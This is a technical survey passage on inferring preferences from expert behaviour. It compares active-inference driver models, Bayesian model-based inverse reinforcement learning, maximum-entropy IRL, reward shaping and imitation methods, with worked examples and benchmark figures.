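The model's beliefs and choices of action also helped to explain its collisions. In one crash, the simulated driver began to brake correctly as the car ahead slowed. But as the looming signal grew, the driver's belief stopped changing, its choice of action became less decisive and it failed to stop in time. The recordings contained no crashes and few close calls, so none of the model's 20 states represented such events well. The prior on accurate predictions could not correct this, because it rewards accuracy only in situations that appear in the recordings. The best runs of the active inference model and both cloning networks collided in at most 1 per cent of the dense-traffic tests, but other runs did considerably worse.

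In the 2023 version, Wei and colleagues also tried to repair the driver model by keeping the learned preference as a reward and replacing the learned world model with simple equations of motion. The new driver did not crash in any of the scenarios where the original had, but it strayed far from the recorded trajectories more often, probably because the equations did not account for the unpredictability of the car ahead.

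This suggests that the preference was good enough for safe driving and that the crashes came from the model's beliefs. A cloning network has no separate beliefs to replace. But the new driver also used a different planning method, looked 0.6 seconds ahead instead of 3, and no longer penalized ambiguity, and any of these changes could have affected the result. The published version omits the experiment and says only that correcting the world model would probably prevent the crash.

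It also drops the headway example and the variance penalty, and presents the method more generally, with a driver who maximises some reward under some model of the world. Negative expected free energy is one possible reward, so the same estimator works without active inference.

### The return to hand-written preferences

Later driver models from overlapping groups of researchers still use active inference but no longer learn the preferences. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studied drivers who pass an object that may be hiding a pedestrian, or who divide their attention between the road and a phone. Both tasks depend on looking for information, and a model based on QMDP assigns no value to doing so. The paper's model instead simulates many possible futures and how its beliefs would change in each. The researchers set its preferences by hand.

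Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, extended that model to the near-crashes that the car-following model could not handle. They wrote the preference as a product of separate factors for speed, smooth control, lane position, collisions and safety margins, and adjusted 13 parameters by hand until the model behaved similarly to people in two kinds of emergency. The model then did well in a third kind, in which a car turned into the driver's path at an intersection. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of human volunteers'.

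The tuned preference gives a log-probability of −10,000 to a collision at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and −15,000 to leaving the road. Taken literally, this means the driver would rather hit another car at that speed than leave the road. These values reproduce human manoeuvres when combined with the rest of the model, but this does not show that they measure what drivers want.

One experiment in that study also points to the effect of limited planning, which the joint estimator leaves out. When an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane at a particular angle, most human volunteers crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of simulations. When Schumann and colleagues had it evaluate ten times as many possible manoeuvres, the figure fell to 52 per cent, so many of the crashes were due to limited planning. Wei and colleagues' estimator assumes that the driver has worked out the long-run cost of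 every action, so it would have to attribute these crashes to strange preferences or mistaken beliefs.

Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that tuning by hand is impractical on a large scale, and recommend an estimation method from Wei's group for future work. They also argue against relying on recordings alone, because emergencies are rare in them. When they tested a leading machine-learned model on the swerving car, it did not behave much like a human driver.

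*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest model in this line. The model again starts from the hand-tuned version, although Wei co-wrote the paper. It estimates how good or bad a driver feels by comparing the pragmatic value of the driver's current prospects with what the driver expected a moment earlier, so the hand-written preference now determines the simulated driver's emotions as well as its actions.

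## Estimating reward and believed dynamics together without active inference

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) kept the structure of the driver models but gave the expert an ordinary reward instead of a prior preference. They also had a different aim, which was to get controllers that perform well, and they used the expert's beliefs mainly for that purpose.

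### An expert with a model of its own

The method is for offline learning, in which the learner has only recordings and cannot act in the real environment. Researchers usually fit a model of the dynamics to the recordings, then freeze it and use it as a simulator while they estimate the reward. As with R-AIF, a policy trained in the simulator can exploit the simulator's mistakes. A common remedy is a pessimistic penalty, which lowers the reward wherever the model's predictions seem uncertain, but this requires designing a good measure of uncertainty.

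Wei and colleagues instead estimate the reward R(s, a) and the dynamics the expert believes in, P̂(s′|s, a), at the same time. The expert sees the state s directly and chooses actions by a softmax over their long-run values:

π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s, a), with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_P̂[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

V is a soft maximum, the counterpart of the soft minimum in the driver model. Let θ stand for all the parameters of R and P̂. By Bayes' rule, their probability given the recordings D is

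P(θ|D) ∝ P(θ) · Π π(a|s), with the prior P(θ) ∝ exp(λ Σ log P̂(s′|s, a))

where the product and the sum run over the recorded steps. The most probable parameters therefore maximise the average of

log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s′|s, a)

As in the driver model, λ sets how closely the prior ties the expert's beliefs to what the recordings show. The prior is unusual because it is calculated from the same recordings as the likelihood.

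Without it, the reward and the beliefs cannot be identified separately, as was the case for the drivers. For any other dynamics P′, the reward R′ = R − γ(E_P′[V] − E_P̂[V]) leaves every long-run value unchanged, so it produces the same behaviour. An expert who believes that an action leads to a state worth 10 instead of 6 will act the same way if the action's immediate reward is 4γ lower.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had already fitted reward and dynamics together by maximum likelihood. They argued that an expert's choices contain information even about unrecorded transitions, and they obtained more accurate estimates from less data on a synthetic problem and a transfer task. They allowed the agent's beliefs to differ from the real dynamics but had no prior on the accuracy of those beliefs.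 Their likelihood becomes Wei and colleagues' objective with λ = 1 if the believed and real dynamics are assumed to be identical. Their algorithm computes a value for every state and action, which limits it to small problems.

### The algorithm

Wei and colleagues replaced these exact calculations with neural networks and simulated samples. They first train seven networks to predict the recorded transitions and keep the five most accurate. Their main algorithm, BM-IRL (Bayesian model-based IRL), then repeats four steps:

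1. Improve the policy by letting it practise in the learned model under the current reward.
2. From recorded states, simulate two sets of futures. One set begins with the expert's recorded action and the other with an action from the current policy, which also chooses all the later actions in both sets.
3. Raise the reward along the futures that begin with the expert's action, and lower it along the others.
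4. Adjust the dynamics so that the expert's actions lead to more valuable states and the policy's own actions to less valuable ones, while still predicting the recorded transitions well.

Steps 3 and 4 both make the expert's actions more probable, one by changing the estimate of what the expert wants and the other by changing the estimate of what the expert believes. Each round makes one small update to the reward and 50 to the dynamics.

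RM-IRL (robust model-based IRL), a variant for large λ, compares the expert's recorded trajectories directly with simulated ones. Its dynamics step only fits the dynamics model to the recordings and lowers the value of the trajectories the policy produces in that model.

### How an accuracy prior produces caution

The central result comes from rewriting the likelihood. The log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). When these differences are added up along the expert's trajectories, with later steps discounted, most of the values cancel and three terms remain:

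E_expert[R] − E[V(s₀)] + γ E_expert[E_P̂[V(s′)] − E_P[V(s′)]]

Here s₀ is the starting state, P is the real dynamics, and E_expert is a discounted sum over the expert's steps. The last term measures optimism, meaning how much better the expert's actions turn out under the believed dynamics than under the real ones. With a weak prior, the fit can explain the expert's choices by attributing overly optimistic beliefs to the expert. A large λ makes the two dynamics agree on the recorded transitions, so this term is close to zero.

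The remaining terms include −V(s₀), where V(s₀) is the best long-run value the policy can achieve in the model. Maximising the likelihood therefore favours dynamics that make this value low. The data largely determine the model's predictions for recorded transitions, so fitting lowers the value by making unrecorded actions lead to low-value states. A policy trained in this model learns to avoid those actions.

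Suppose an expert at a junction always takes road A, which leads to a place with a long-run value of 2, and nobody has recorded what happens on road B. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, a model in which B leads to a place worth 5 gives the expert's choice a probability of only 5 per cent. If B leads to a place worth 0, the probability is 88 per cent, so joint estimation favours the model with the worse outcome for B. A two-stage method cannot revise its dynamics model when it estimates the reward. If that model predicts that B leads to a place the expert likes, the method has to lower the reward there to explain the choice.

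The expert may have ignored B out of habit or not known about it. The fitted model is deliberately pessimistic away from the recorded transitions and may be quite wrong there, so it is a poor guide to what the expert believed about untried actions. Pessimism also does not help a policy once an accident has pushed it into unfamiliar states. The simulated drivers that left their lane may have had a similar problem, since their fitted model predicted almost no way to return to it.

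Wei and colleagues prove that the optimism term is at most γR_max√(2ε)/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward plus the largest possible entropy of the policy, and ε is the average KL divergence between the real and believed dynamics on the expert's data. This bound is very loose. In their robot experiments, where γ was 0.99, ε would have to be below about five billionths to guarantee an optimism term under 1 per cent of the largest possible total reward, even ignoring the entropy. The term may well be small at ordinary levels of accuracy, but the proof does not show this.

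They also bound the difference between the expert's and the learner's performance in the real environment. In this bound, errors in the dynamics carry an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) compared with errors in the policy, which supports the emphasis on an accurate model. But the theorem assumes that the learner never visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as the expert does. Pessimism is supposed to keep the learner near the expert's data, and the theorem assumes this closeness, so it does not prove that pessimism makes a policy robust.

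### A grid with 25 tiles

The first experiment tested the effect of λ. An expert crossed a 5×5 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right and supplied 100 trajectories of 50 steps. The reward was log P̃(s), the logarithm of a probability distribution over tiles, so the expert had the pragmatic part of an active inference agent without the epistemic part. The table shows how much probability each method assigned to the goal and to the two tiles beside it.

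| | Goal tile | Goal and two adjacent tiles |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage method | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

A stronger prior gave a more accurate reward, although raising λ from 0.5 to 10 made no real difference. The trajectories imagined under the two-stage model and under BM-IRL with the weakest prior often included diagonal moves, which were impossible in this grid. The two-stage model's diagonal moves went in random directions, while those of BM-IRL tended to point towards the goal, as the theory predicts for an agent with wishful beliefs about the dynamics.

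### Simulated robots

The main experiments used three simulated bodies that have to run or hop forwards in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. Wei and colleagues gave their algorithms ten expert trajectories for learning the reward and a larger dataset for learning the dynamics. The data came from D4RL, a public collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. As *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes them, the "medium" datasets come from a policy whose training stopped early, and the "medium-expert" datasets are an equal mix of medium and expert data. The "medium-replay" datasets contain experience collected while training the medium policy.

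Two of the four competing methods, behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, imitate the expert without using the larger dataset. CLARE matches how often the data visit each state and action. The strongest competitor was ML-IRL, a two-stage method with a pessimistic penalty, from Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*. Its four designers all worked on the Bayesian method too. Their own tests, with 5,000 expert demonstrations, give an idea of the standard to beat. The figures are average total rewards per episode:

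| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL, medium data | 2,453 | 7,641 | 3,989 |
| ML-IRL, medium-replay data | 3,046 | 9,237 | 3,995 |
| ML-IRL, medium-expert data | 3,347 | 11,231 | 4,201 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,801 | 4,472 | 2,329 |
| ValueDICE | 3,073 | 1,125 | 3,191 |
| Expert | 3,512 | 12,175 | 5,384 |

CLARE came close to the expert on Hopper but never reached 1,000 on the other two bodies.

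Wei and colleagues reported their scores in a bar chart, averaged over five training runs. Their algorithms did best in six of the nine combinations of body and dataset, and came very close in two more. ML-IRL was clearly better on HalfCheetah with medium-replay data. Wei and colleagues suggest that this dataset covers so little of the expert's behaviour that their worst-case training became too cautious. On Hopper, most methods did about equally well.

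BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven of the nine combinations, but its training was less stable, with performance alternating between near-optimal and mediocre. On Hopper with medium data, its average performance was much lower than RM-IRL's, although its best performance was as good.

These results were strong for 2023, but they are weaker evidence about why the method works. Wei and colleagues took the competitors' scores from Zeng and colleagues instead of rerunning the methods, and they did not report MuJoCo results for different values of λ. The best support for the proposed mechanism is a remark in their appendix that giving too little weight to the worst-case term led to severe exploitation of the model's errors. The method therefore replaces designing a penalty with the easier task of tuning a weight.

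The experiments also cannot show whether the method recovers an expert's beliefs about the dynamics. The D4RL experts are policies trained by trial and error with an algorithm that does not model them, so they have no such beliefs.

### Offline methods since 2023

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect this problem to economics, where researchers have long inferred people's preferences from sequences of choices. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and Wei and colleagues' prior is an adjustable version of it. When the reward is known, researchers can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what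 servers believed about the effect of serving in different directions.

Several newer methods do not use a separate model of the expert's beliefs. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), Kang and colleagues train one network to estimate Q(s, a) and another to estimate the expected value of the next state, then obtain the reward by subtraction. They learn the expected value from real transitions, so their method in effect assumes rational expectations. It also requires knowing the reward of one action in every state in advance. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) combines maximum-likelihood IRL with conservative Q-learning, which applies pessimism to the values rather than the dynamics by lowering the estimated value of actions missing from the data.

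Another approach rates recorded transitions by their similarity to the expert's and runs ordinary offline reinforcement learning on the results. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) lists scores for one such method, CLUE, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. With medium-expert data, CLUE scored 90 on HalfCheetah, 97 on Hopper and 109 on Walker2D, though it needed more than one expert trajectory. A method can therefore do very well on this benchmark without estimating beliefs.

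Researchers have continued to study uncertain dynamics in settings where the reward is given. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats the dynamics model as a random variable, so the learned values account for uncertainty in the model.

### Comparison with the driver model

The closest relative of BM-IRL is the driver model in Wei, McDonald and colleagues' *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (2023). The two methods compare as follows:

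| | Driver model | BM-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert knows about the state | A belief based on noisy observations | The state itself |
| What the expert wants | A preference P̃(s) that sums to one | A reward R(s, a) |
| Score for one step | −EFE(s, a) | R(s, a) |
| Planning | Soft recursion, 30 steps ahead | Soft recursion, discounted by γ |
| Choice of action | Softmax | Softmax |
| Likelihood term | log π(a\|b) | log π(a\|s) |
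| Accuracy prior | λ log P(o\|h) | λ log P̂(s′\|s, a) |
| Penalty on noisy observations | Yes | Not needed |

The main difference is in the score for one step. Writing out the driver's expected free energy gives

−EFE(s, a) = E[log P̃(s′)] + H(P(s′|s, a)) − E[H(P(o′|s′))]

The first term is an ordinary reward, like the one in the grid experiment. The other terms, a bonus for unpredictable next states and a penalty for noisy observations, are what remains of the epistemic part. Requiring P̃ to sum to one only fixes a constant added to every reward, and that constant makes no difference when the planning horizon is fixed.

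For any given beliefs, a free reward R(s, a) can be set equal to −EFE(s, a), so it can fit the recorded actions at least as well as active inference can. Active inference is therefore the more restrictive model. With the driver model's 20 states and 15 actions, a free reward has 300 adjustable numbers, while the preference has 19.

The restriction also links the driver's preferences to the driver's beliefs, because both entropies depend on the world model. This is why the driver model needed its variance penalty. BM-IRL can still fail to distinguish a low reward from a pessimistic prediction, but observation noise does not affect its reward.

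## Comparison with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The softmax expert in the driver model and in BM-IRL comes from maximum-entropy IRL, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed to predict the routes of taxi drivers. Prior preference learning only predicts the expert's next observation, but in a simple enough environment this prediction contains the same reward as maximum-entropy IRL, plus a term that does not affect which policy is best.

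### Matching an expert's feature counts

Earlier IRL methods described each state by a list of features f and assumed that its reward was a weighted sum, θ·f. A learner that accumulates the same feature totals as the expert, on average, then earns the same reward whatever the weights are. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this leaves a lot open. Besides the usual ambiguity about the reward, many policies produce the same totals. Among the distributions over routes that match the expert's totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. If actions have predictable results, the distribution is

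P(route) ∝ exp(θ·f_route)

where f_route is the total of the features along the route. Equally rewarding routes are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a route e, or about 2.7, times as likely.

An alternative to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applied a softmax at each junction, scoring each road by the best route that starts with it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The alternative gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy method gives each route a probability of one third, because it takes into account that the shared road has two good continuations.

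Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, in a network of over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features included road type, speed and turns. Given the start and destination of a new trip, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route covered 79 per cent of the distance the driver actually travelled, against 77 per cent for the junction model and 72 per cent for choosing the fastest route. The gain over the junction model was small by this measure, but the maximum-entropy model also assigned a typical trip almost three times the probability that the junction model did.

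### Experts who cannot choose their luck

For actions with random results, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each route's weight by the probability of its outcomes. This approximation can predict reckless behaviour from a sensible expert. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates the problem with a risky shortcut. In a version with simpler numbers, a safe route earns 1, while the shortcut earns 3 half the time and −100 otherwise. The weights are e¹ = 2.7 for the safe route and ½e³ = 10.0 for a lucky shortcut, so the formula predicts that the expert will take the shortcut 79 per cent of the time, even though the shortcut's average reward is −48.5. This happens because the formula subtracts only log 2 from the lucky outcome's reward, as if the expert could choose that outcome.

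Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the problem by maximising the entropy of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. With a discount factor γ, the result is the softmax expert of BM-IRL, except that it knows the real dynamics:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

where V is again the soft maximum of Q. The average over outcomes now comes before the exponential, so the shortcut's two outcomes count together and the expert practically never takes it. Most later work uses this version. A recent example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), extends it to large populations in which each agent responds to what the others do on average.

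A small corridor shows what such an expert does. It has three cells, numbered 1 to 3, and the expert moves left or right at each step. A move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 2 whenever it ends a step in cell 3, and γ is 0.5. Solving the equations gives soft values of V₁ = 2.438, V₂ = 4.176 and V₃ = 4.246, and the following behaviour:

| Move | Reward | Probability | Log-probability |
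|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0.295 | −1.219 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.705 | −0.350 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.052 | −2.957 |
| 2 → 3 | 2 | 0.948 | −0.053 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 0.116 | −2.158 |
| 3 → 3 | 2 | 0.884 | −0.123 |

An agent that always moved right would collect the most reward. The expert usually moves right, but it makes more mistakes where a mistake loses less reward.

Maximum-entropy IRL works backwards from recorded moves to the reward, by adjusting θ to make the moves as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

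expert's feature counts − feature counts expected under the current θ

with later steps discounted. Suppose a researcher knows that only arrivals in cell 3 matter, but not how much. Starting from cell 1, the expert has a discounted average of 0.747 arrivals. A first guess of θ = 1 implies an expert with only 0.538, so the gradient is positive and θ goes up. The two counts agree at θ = 2.

The algorithm is slow because it has to solve the planning problem again after every change to θ. Agents trained with Shin and colleagues' version, which divided observations into cells, never learned Acrobot. Gleave and Toyer describe guided cost learning, which needs less computation because it takes only a few reinforcement learning steps after each change of reward. It reweights the sampled trajectories to correct for the incomplete planning.

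### Expected free energy in place of reward

The driver models of Wei and colleagues use the same recursion. Setting r(s, a) = −EFE(s, a) and reversing the sign of their long-run costs gives the equations above, without the discounting. Their log-likelihood, Σ log π(a_t|b_t), is therefore the same as in maximum-entropy IRL, except that the driver acts on a belief b instead of a visible state.

The log preference, log P̃, also corresponds to the feature weights in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Negative expected free energy contains the term E[log P̃(s′)], so log P̃ gives one weight for each hidden state, and the matching features are the expected visits to those states. If the world model is held fixed, fitting raises the preference for states that, under that model, the recorded actions lead to more often than the fitted policy's actions would.

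Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL takes the dynamics as known, so at its optimum the policy matches the expert's feature counts in the real environment, up to sampling error. The driver model has no such guarantee because its visit counts come from a world model that is also being estimated. This is how its simulated cars could end up outside their lane.

### What next-observation prediction learns

Shin and colleagues' preference network sees neither the expert's actions nor any reward. To find out what it learns, suppose that the expert is a softmax expert like the one in the corridor, that the state is visible, that actions have predictable results and that each action leads to a different next state. Anyone who sees the next state then knows which action the expert took, so a perfect predictor must give that state the same probability as the action:

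log p(s′|s) = log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The second equality uses the expert's softmax rule, and the third uses the definition of Q. The final expression contains the expert's reward and a term that depends only on the states before and after the move.

Reinforcement learning researchers know this term as potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, for any function Φ of the state. The reason is that the additions cancel. Over three successive states they contribute

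[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

As the trajectory gets longer, the discount shrinks the first of the remaining terms towards zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of change preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

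In the learned preference, Φ is the expert's own soft value V. The moves 1 → 1 and 1 → 2 both earn a reward of 0, but their log-probabilities differ by γ(V₂ − V₁) = 0.5 × (4.176 − 2.438) = 0.869. Since the rewards are equal, this difference comes entirely from what the expert expects to gain later. The local preference in the mountain car favours backing up the slope for the same reason.

The drawback is that the learned preferences combine r and V into a single sum. Maximum-entropy IRL with the right feature would recover a reward of 2 for cell 3, which would still be useful if the corridor changed.

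The identity also assumes that different actions lead to different states and that the expert's softmax has a temperature of 1. If a third action let the expert wait in cell 1, waiting and moving left would have the same result, and the predictor would add their probabilities. In general, when n equally good actions lead to the same state, the learned reward for going there is too high by log n. If the expert's choices follow exp(Q/α), the log-probabilities equal the shaped reward divided by α. This scaling makes no difference to an agent that only maximises reward, but it changes the balance between reward and epistemic value. Shin and colleagues' experts came from a public collection of trained reinforcement learning agents, which need not choose by a softmax, and their networks predicted continuous observations. The derivation therefore explains why their method can work, but their learned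 rewards will have matched it only loosely.

### Learners that surpass the expert and learners that copy it

Suppose a new agent in the corridor receives the log-probabilities in the table as its rewards and maximises their discounted sum, with the expert's γ of 0.5. The shaping cancels, so the agent learns the policy that is best for the true reward and always moves right. Its discounted true reward is 2.00 from cell 1 and 4.00 from cell 2, compared with 1.49 and 3.62 for the expert. The agent doesn't copy the expert's mistakes because their lower log-probabilities show that the expert found them less attractive than its usual moves.

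Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey saw a similar improvement when they recovered a cost function from five clumsy attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. A controller that was optimal for the learned cost did better than the demonstrations on the true cost. For quadratic costs like the one in that test, they could guarantee that such a controller would never do worse than the demonstrations. The experiments of Shin and colleagues show less sign of such improvement, since prior preference learning did about as well as behaviour cloning on MountainCar and worse on CartPole.

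The cancellation works only if the new agent uses the expert's discount factor γ. With a different factor γ′, each step has a leftover reward of (γ − γ′)V(s′). An agent more patient than the expert (γ′ > γ) is therefore penalised for entering the states the expert valued most. In the corridor, moving right happens to remain the best policy. In practice, nobody knows what discount factor describes a human demonstrator.

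Many modern algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for varying its actions. With a bonus of the same strength as the expert's, the agent copies the expert exactly, including the wasted moves in cell 1. If all future soft values are zero, the soft value of the present state is log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σ_a π(a|s), which is log 1 = 0 because the probabilities sum to one. Zero is therefore a consistent value for every state, and the softmax over log π(a|s) returns π(a|s). This holds for any discount factor. Gleave and Toyer prove more generally that potential-based shaping never changes the policy of such an agent, provided the discount factor is the same.

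In Shin and colleagues' derivation, the best distribution over the next action is a softmax of negative expected free energy with a precision of 1. An agent using this distribution would copy the expert, but their main algorithm is Q-learning, which can surpass the expert.

### Random outcomes

When actions have random results, the next state no longer reveals what the expert chose. The predictor learns

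p(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

which mixes the expert's choices with luck. Gleave and Toyer note that there may then be no function of s and s′ that equals log π(a|s), because a good action and a bad one can lead to the same state.

Two invented machines show how much this matters. On the prize machine, the left button pays a prize worth 100 one time in ten, and the right button never pays. A softmax expert presses left more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the predictor learns a probability of 0.1 for a prize and 0.9 for no prize. The learned preference therefore ranks losing above winning. On the colour machine, green is worth 1 and red nothing. One button always gives green, one always gives red and the third gives each half the time. The expert's choices produce green 66 per cent of the time. The table shows the average learned reward for each button, first with the log-probability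 alone and then with epistemic value added:

| Button | Average true reward | Expert's probability | Log-probability alone | With epistemic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize machine, left | 10 | over 0.999 | −0.325 | 0.000 |
| Prize machine, right | 0 | under 0.001 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Colour machine, green | 1 | 0.507 | −0.415 | −0.415 |
| Colour machine, half and half | 0.5 | 0.307 | −0.747 | −0.054 |
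| Colour machine, red | 0 | 0.186 | −1.079 | −1.079 |

If its reward is the log-probability alone, a reward-maximising agent presses the right button on the prize machine and never wins anything. Adding epistemic value corrects this. Wei points out that when the state is visible, the score for an action reduces to minus its risk, −KL(P(s′|s, a) ‖ P̃(s′)). The left button has the better score because it reproduces the expert's outcomes almost perfectly.

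On the colour machine, however, the same term leads the agent to the wrong choice. The half-and-half button comes closest to the expert's 66 per cent of green, so the agent chooses it over the button that always gives green. Some of the red in the expert's record came from mistakes, but an agent that matches outcomes aims for that red too. Shin and colleagues found that the term made little difference in their deterministic tasks, but it could help or harm in a random one.

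### Using the log-policy as a reward

Under random dynamics, only the link between the next state and the action fails. The rest of the derivation holds, since log π(a|s) still equals r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). If the expert's actions are available, a method can therefore clone the policy and use its log-probabilities as a reward. On the prize machine, this gives the left button a reward of about 0 and the right button −10, so the rewards are in the correct order and differ by the correct amount.

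Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea. They train a policy q(a|s) by behaviour cloning and define the reward as

α log [q(a|s) / p(a|s)]

where p is a default policy, such as choosing uniformly at random, and α sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. They call the reward "coherent" because the cloned policy is already optimal for it under that penalty. With a uniform default, the corridor's rewards are those in the earlier table plus log 2, so moving right from cell 1 earns 0.343 and staying there −0.526.

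Reinforcement learning can help even when the agent's policy is already optimal for the reward, because the expert never visited some states and the clone has nothing to imitate there. Watson and colleagues require the policy to fall back on the default in those states, which makes the reward zero. In familiar states, following the expert earns a positive reward on average, so an agent that has strayed can earn more by returning to them. Shin and colleagues' network has no such default.

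A successor, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), adapts the algorithm to harder tasks and much larger cloned policies. It again justifies the reward as a shaped version of the true reward. These methods can't use video without recorded actions unless something else first infers the actions, so next-observation prediction keeps an advantage there.

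Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. Gleave and Toyer show that, at the optimum, the score inside the classifier is also the expert's log-policy, log π(a|s). One can try to undo the shaping by writing the score as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and keeping only g. This recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are sufficiently interconnected. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard benchmarks meet the last condition.

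### Expected free energy as a reward on beliefs

The comparison so far has relied on a visible state. Wei extends it to hidden states by treating the agent's belief b as the state. The standard active inference agent, which scores fixed sequences of actions, then behaves as if its reward at each step were the pragmatic value plus the epistemic value of the next observation. It also plans as if its belief changed according to

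b′(s′) = Σ_s P(s′|s, a) b(s)

No observation appears in this formula. The agent updates its belief from what it observes while acting, but when it plans, it assumes it won't. Wei calls these belief dynamics open-loop. A Bayes-optimal reinforcement learning agent has closed-loop dynamics, in which each possible observation leads to a different belief and a different next action.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two drawers. Before opening one, the agent can look through a keyhole that indicates the correct drawer 90 per cent of the time. A closed-loop planner knows that it will open whichever drawer the keyhole indicates, so looking raises its chance of the prize from 50 to 90 per cent. An open-loop planner compares fixed plans such as "look, then open the left drawer", which succeed half the time, so it assigns no value to looking. The epistemic bonus for looking is 0.368,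 the same as for the test button on the broken machine. The bonus depends on how much the agent learns, not on what the prize is worth. If the prize is worth 1, the bonus replaces most of the 0.4 gain that the open-loop planner leaves out. If the prize is worth 10, the bonus is less than a tenth of the omitted gain of 4, and if the prize is worth nothing, the agent still looks.

Wei's main theorem limits the regret of an open-loop planner, which is its shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy. Without the epistemic bonus, the regret is at most

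B = ε_π/(1 − γ) + (C + 1)γR_max ε_IG/(1 − γ)²

and with the bonus it is at most

B − (C + 1)ε_IG/(1 − γ)

Here ε_IG is the average information gain under the Bayes-optimal policy, R_max is the largest possible absolute reward, and C bounds how much more often the planners reach any belief and action than the optimal policy does. The term ε_π measures the difference in value between the optimal policy's actions and the open-loop planner's, as estimated by that planner.

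The improvement can be very small. The subtracted term is (1 − γ)/(γR_max) times the second term of B, so for γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bonus removes about 1 per cent of that second term. The theorem also assumes that the planner with the bonus does at least as well on ε_π as the one without it, which is part of what a sceptic would want proved.

Sophisticated inference, the recursive version of active inference, plans with closed-loop beliefs and keeps the bonus. Wei observes that it therefore cannot count as an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy, because the agent already values information for its usefulness, and the bonus is added to that value. With a prize worth 1, the agent would value a look through the keyhole at 0.4 for its usefulness plus a bonus of 0.368, though a sharper preference would limit the excess.

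Wei also shows that if the agent evaluates expected free energy along each possible path of hidden states, instead of averaging over the states separately at each step, it is planning with QMDP, the shortcut used in the driver models. The agent then sees no advantage in the keyhole over waiting.

These differences affect what can be inferred about preferences from behaviour. Suppose an expert regularly gives up 0.3 units of reward to look through the keyhole. If the expert is Bayes-optimal, the prize must be worth at least 0.75, because looking adds 0.4 times the prize's value. If the expert minimises expected free energy over fixed plans, looking is worth the lost reward even when the drawers are empty, so the habit gives no information about the prize's value. An estimator based on QMDP would have to treat the habit as noise or assume some other reason for looking.

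## Comparison with imitation by matching the expert's distribution

Maximum-entropy IRL estimates a reward and then trains an agent to maximise it. If the agent only has to imitate the expert, it can skip the reward and practise until it visits the same situations and takes the same actions in them as often as the expert does. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that both methods lead to the same policy. Expected free energy (EFE) also compares two distributions, so an active inference agent with a preference learned from an expert works similarly. But in deterministic environments, its objective lacks the term that would make the agent match the expert.

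### Occupancy measures

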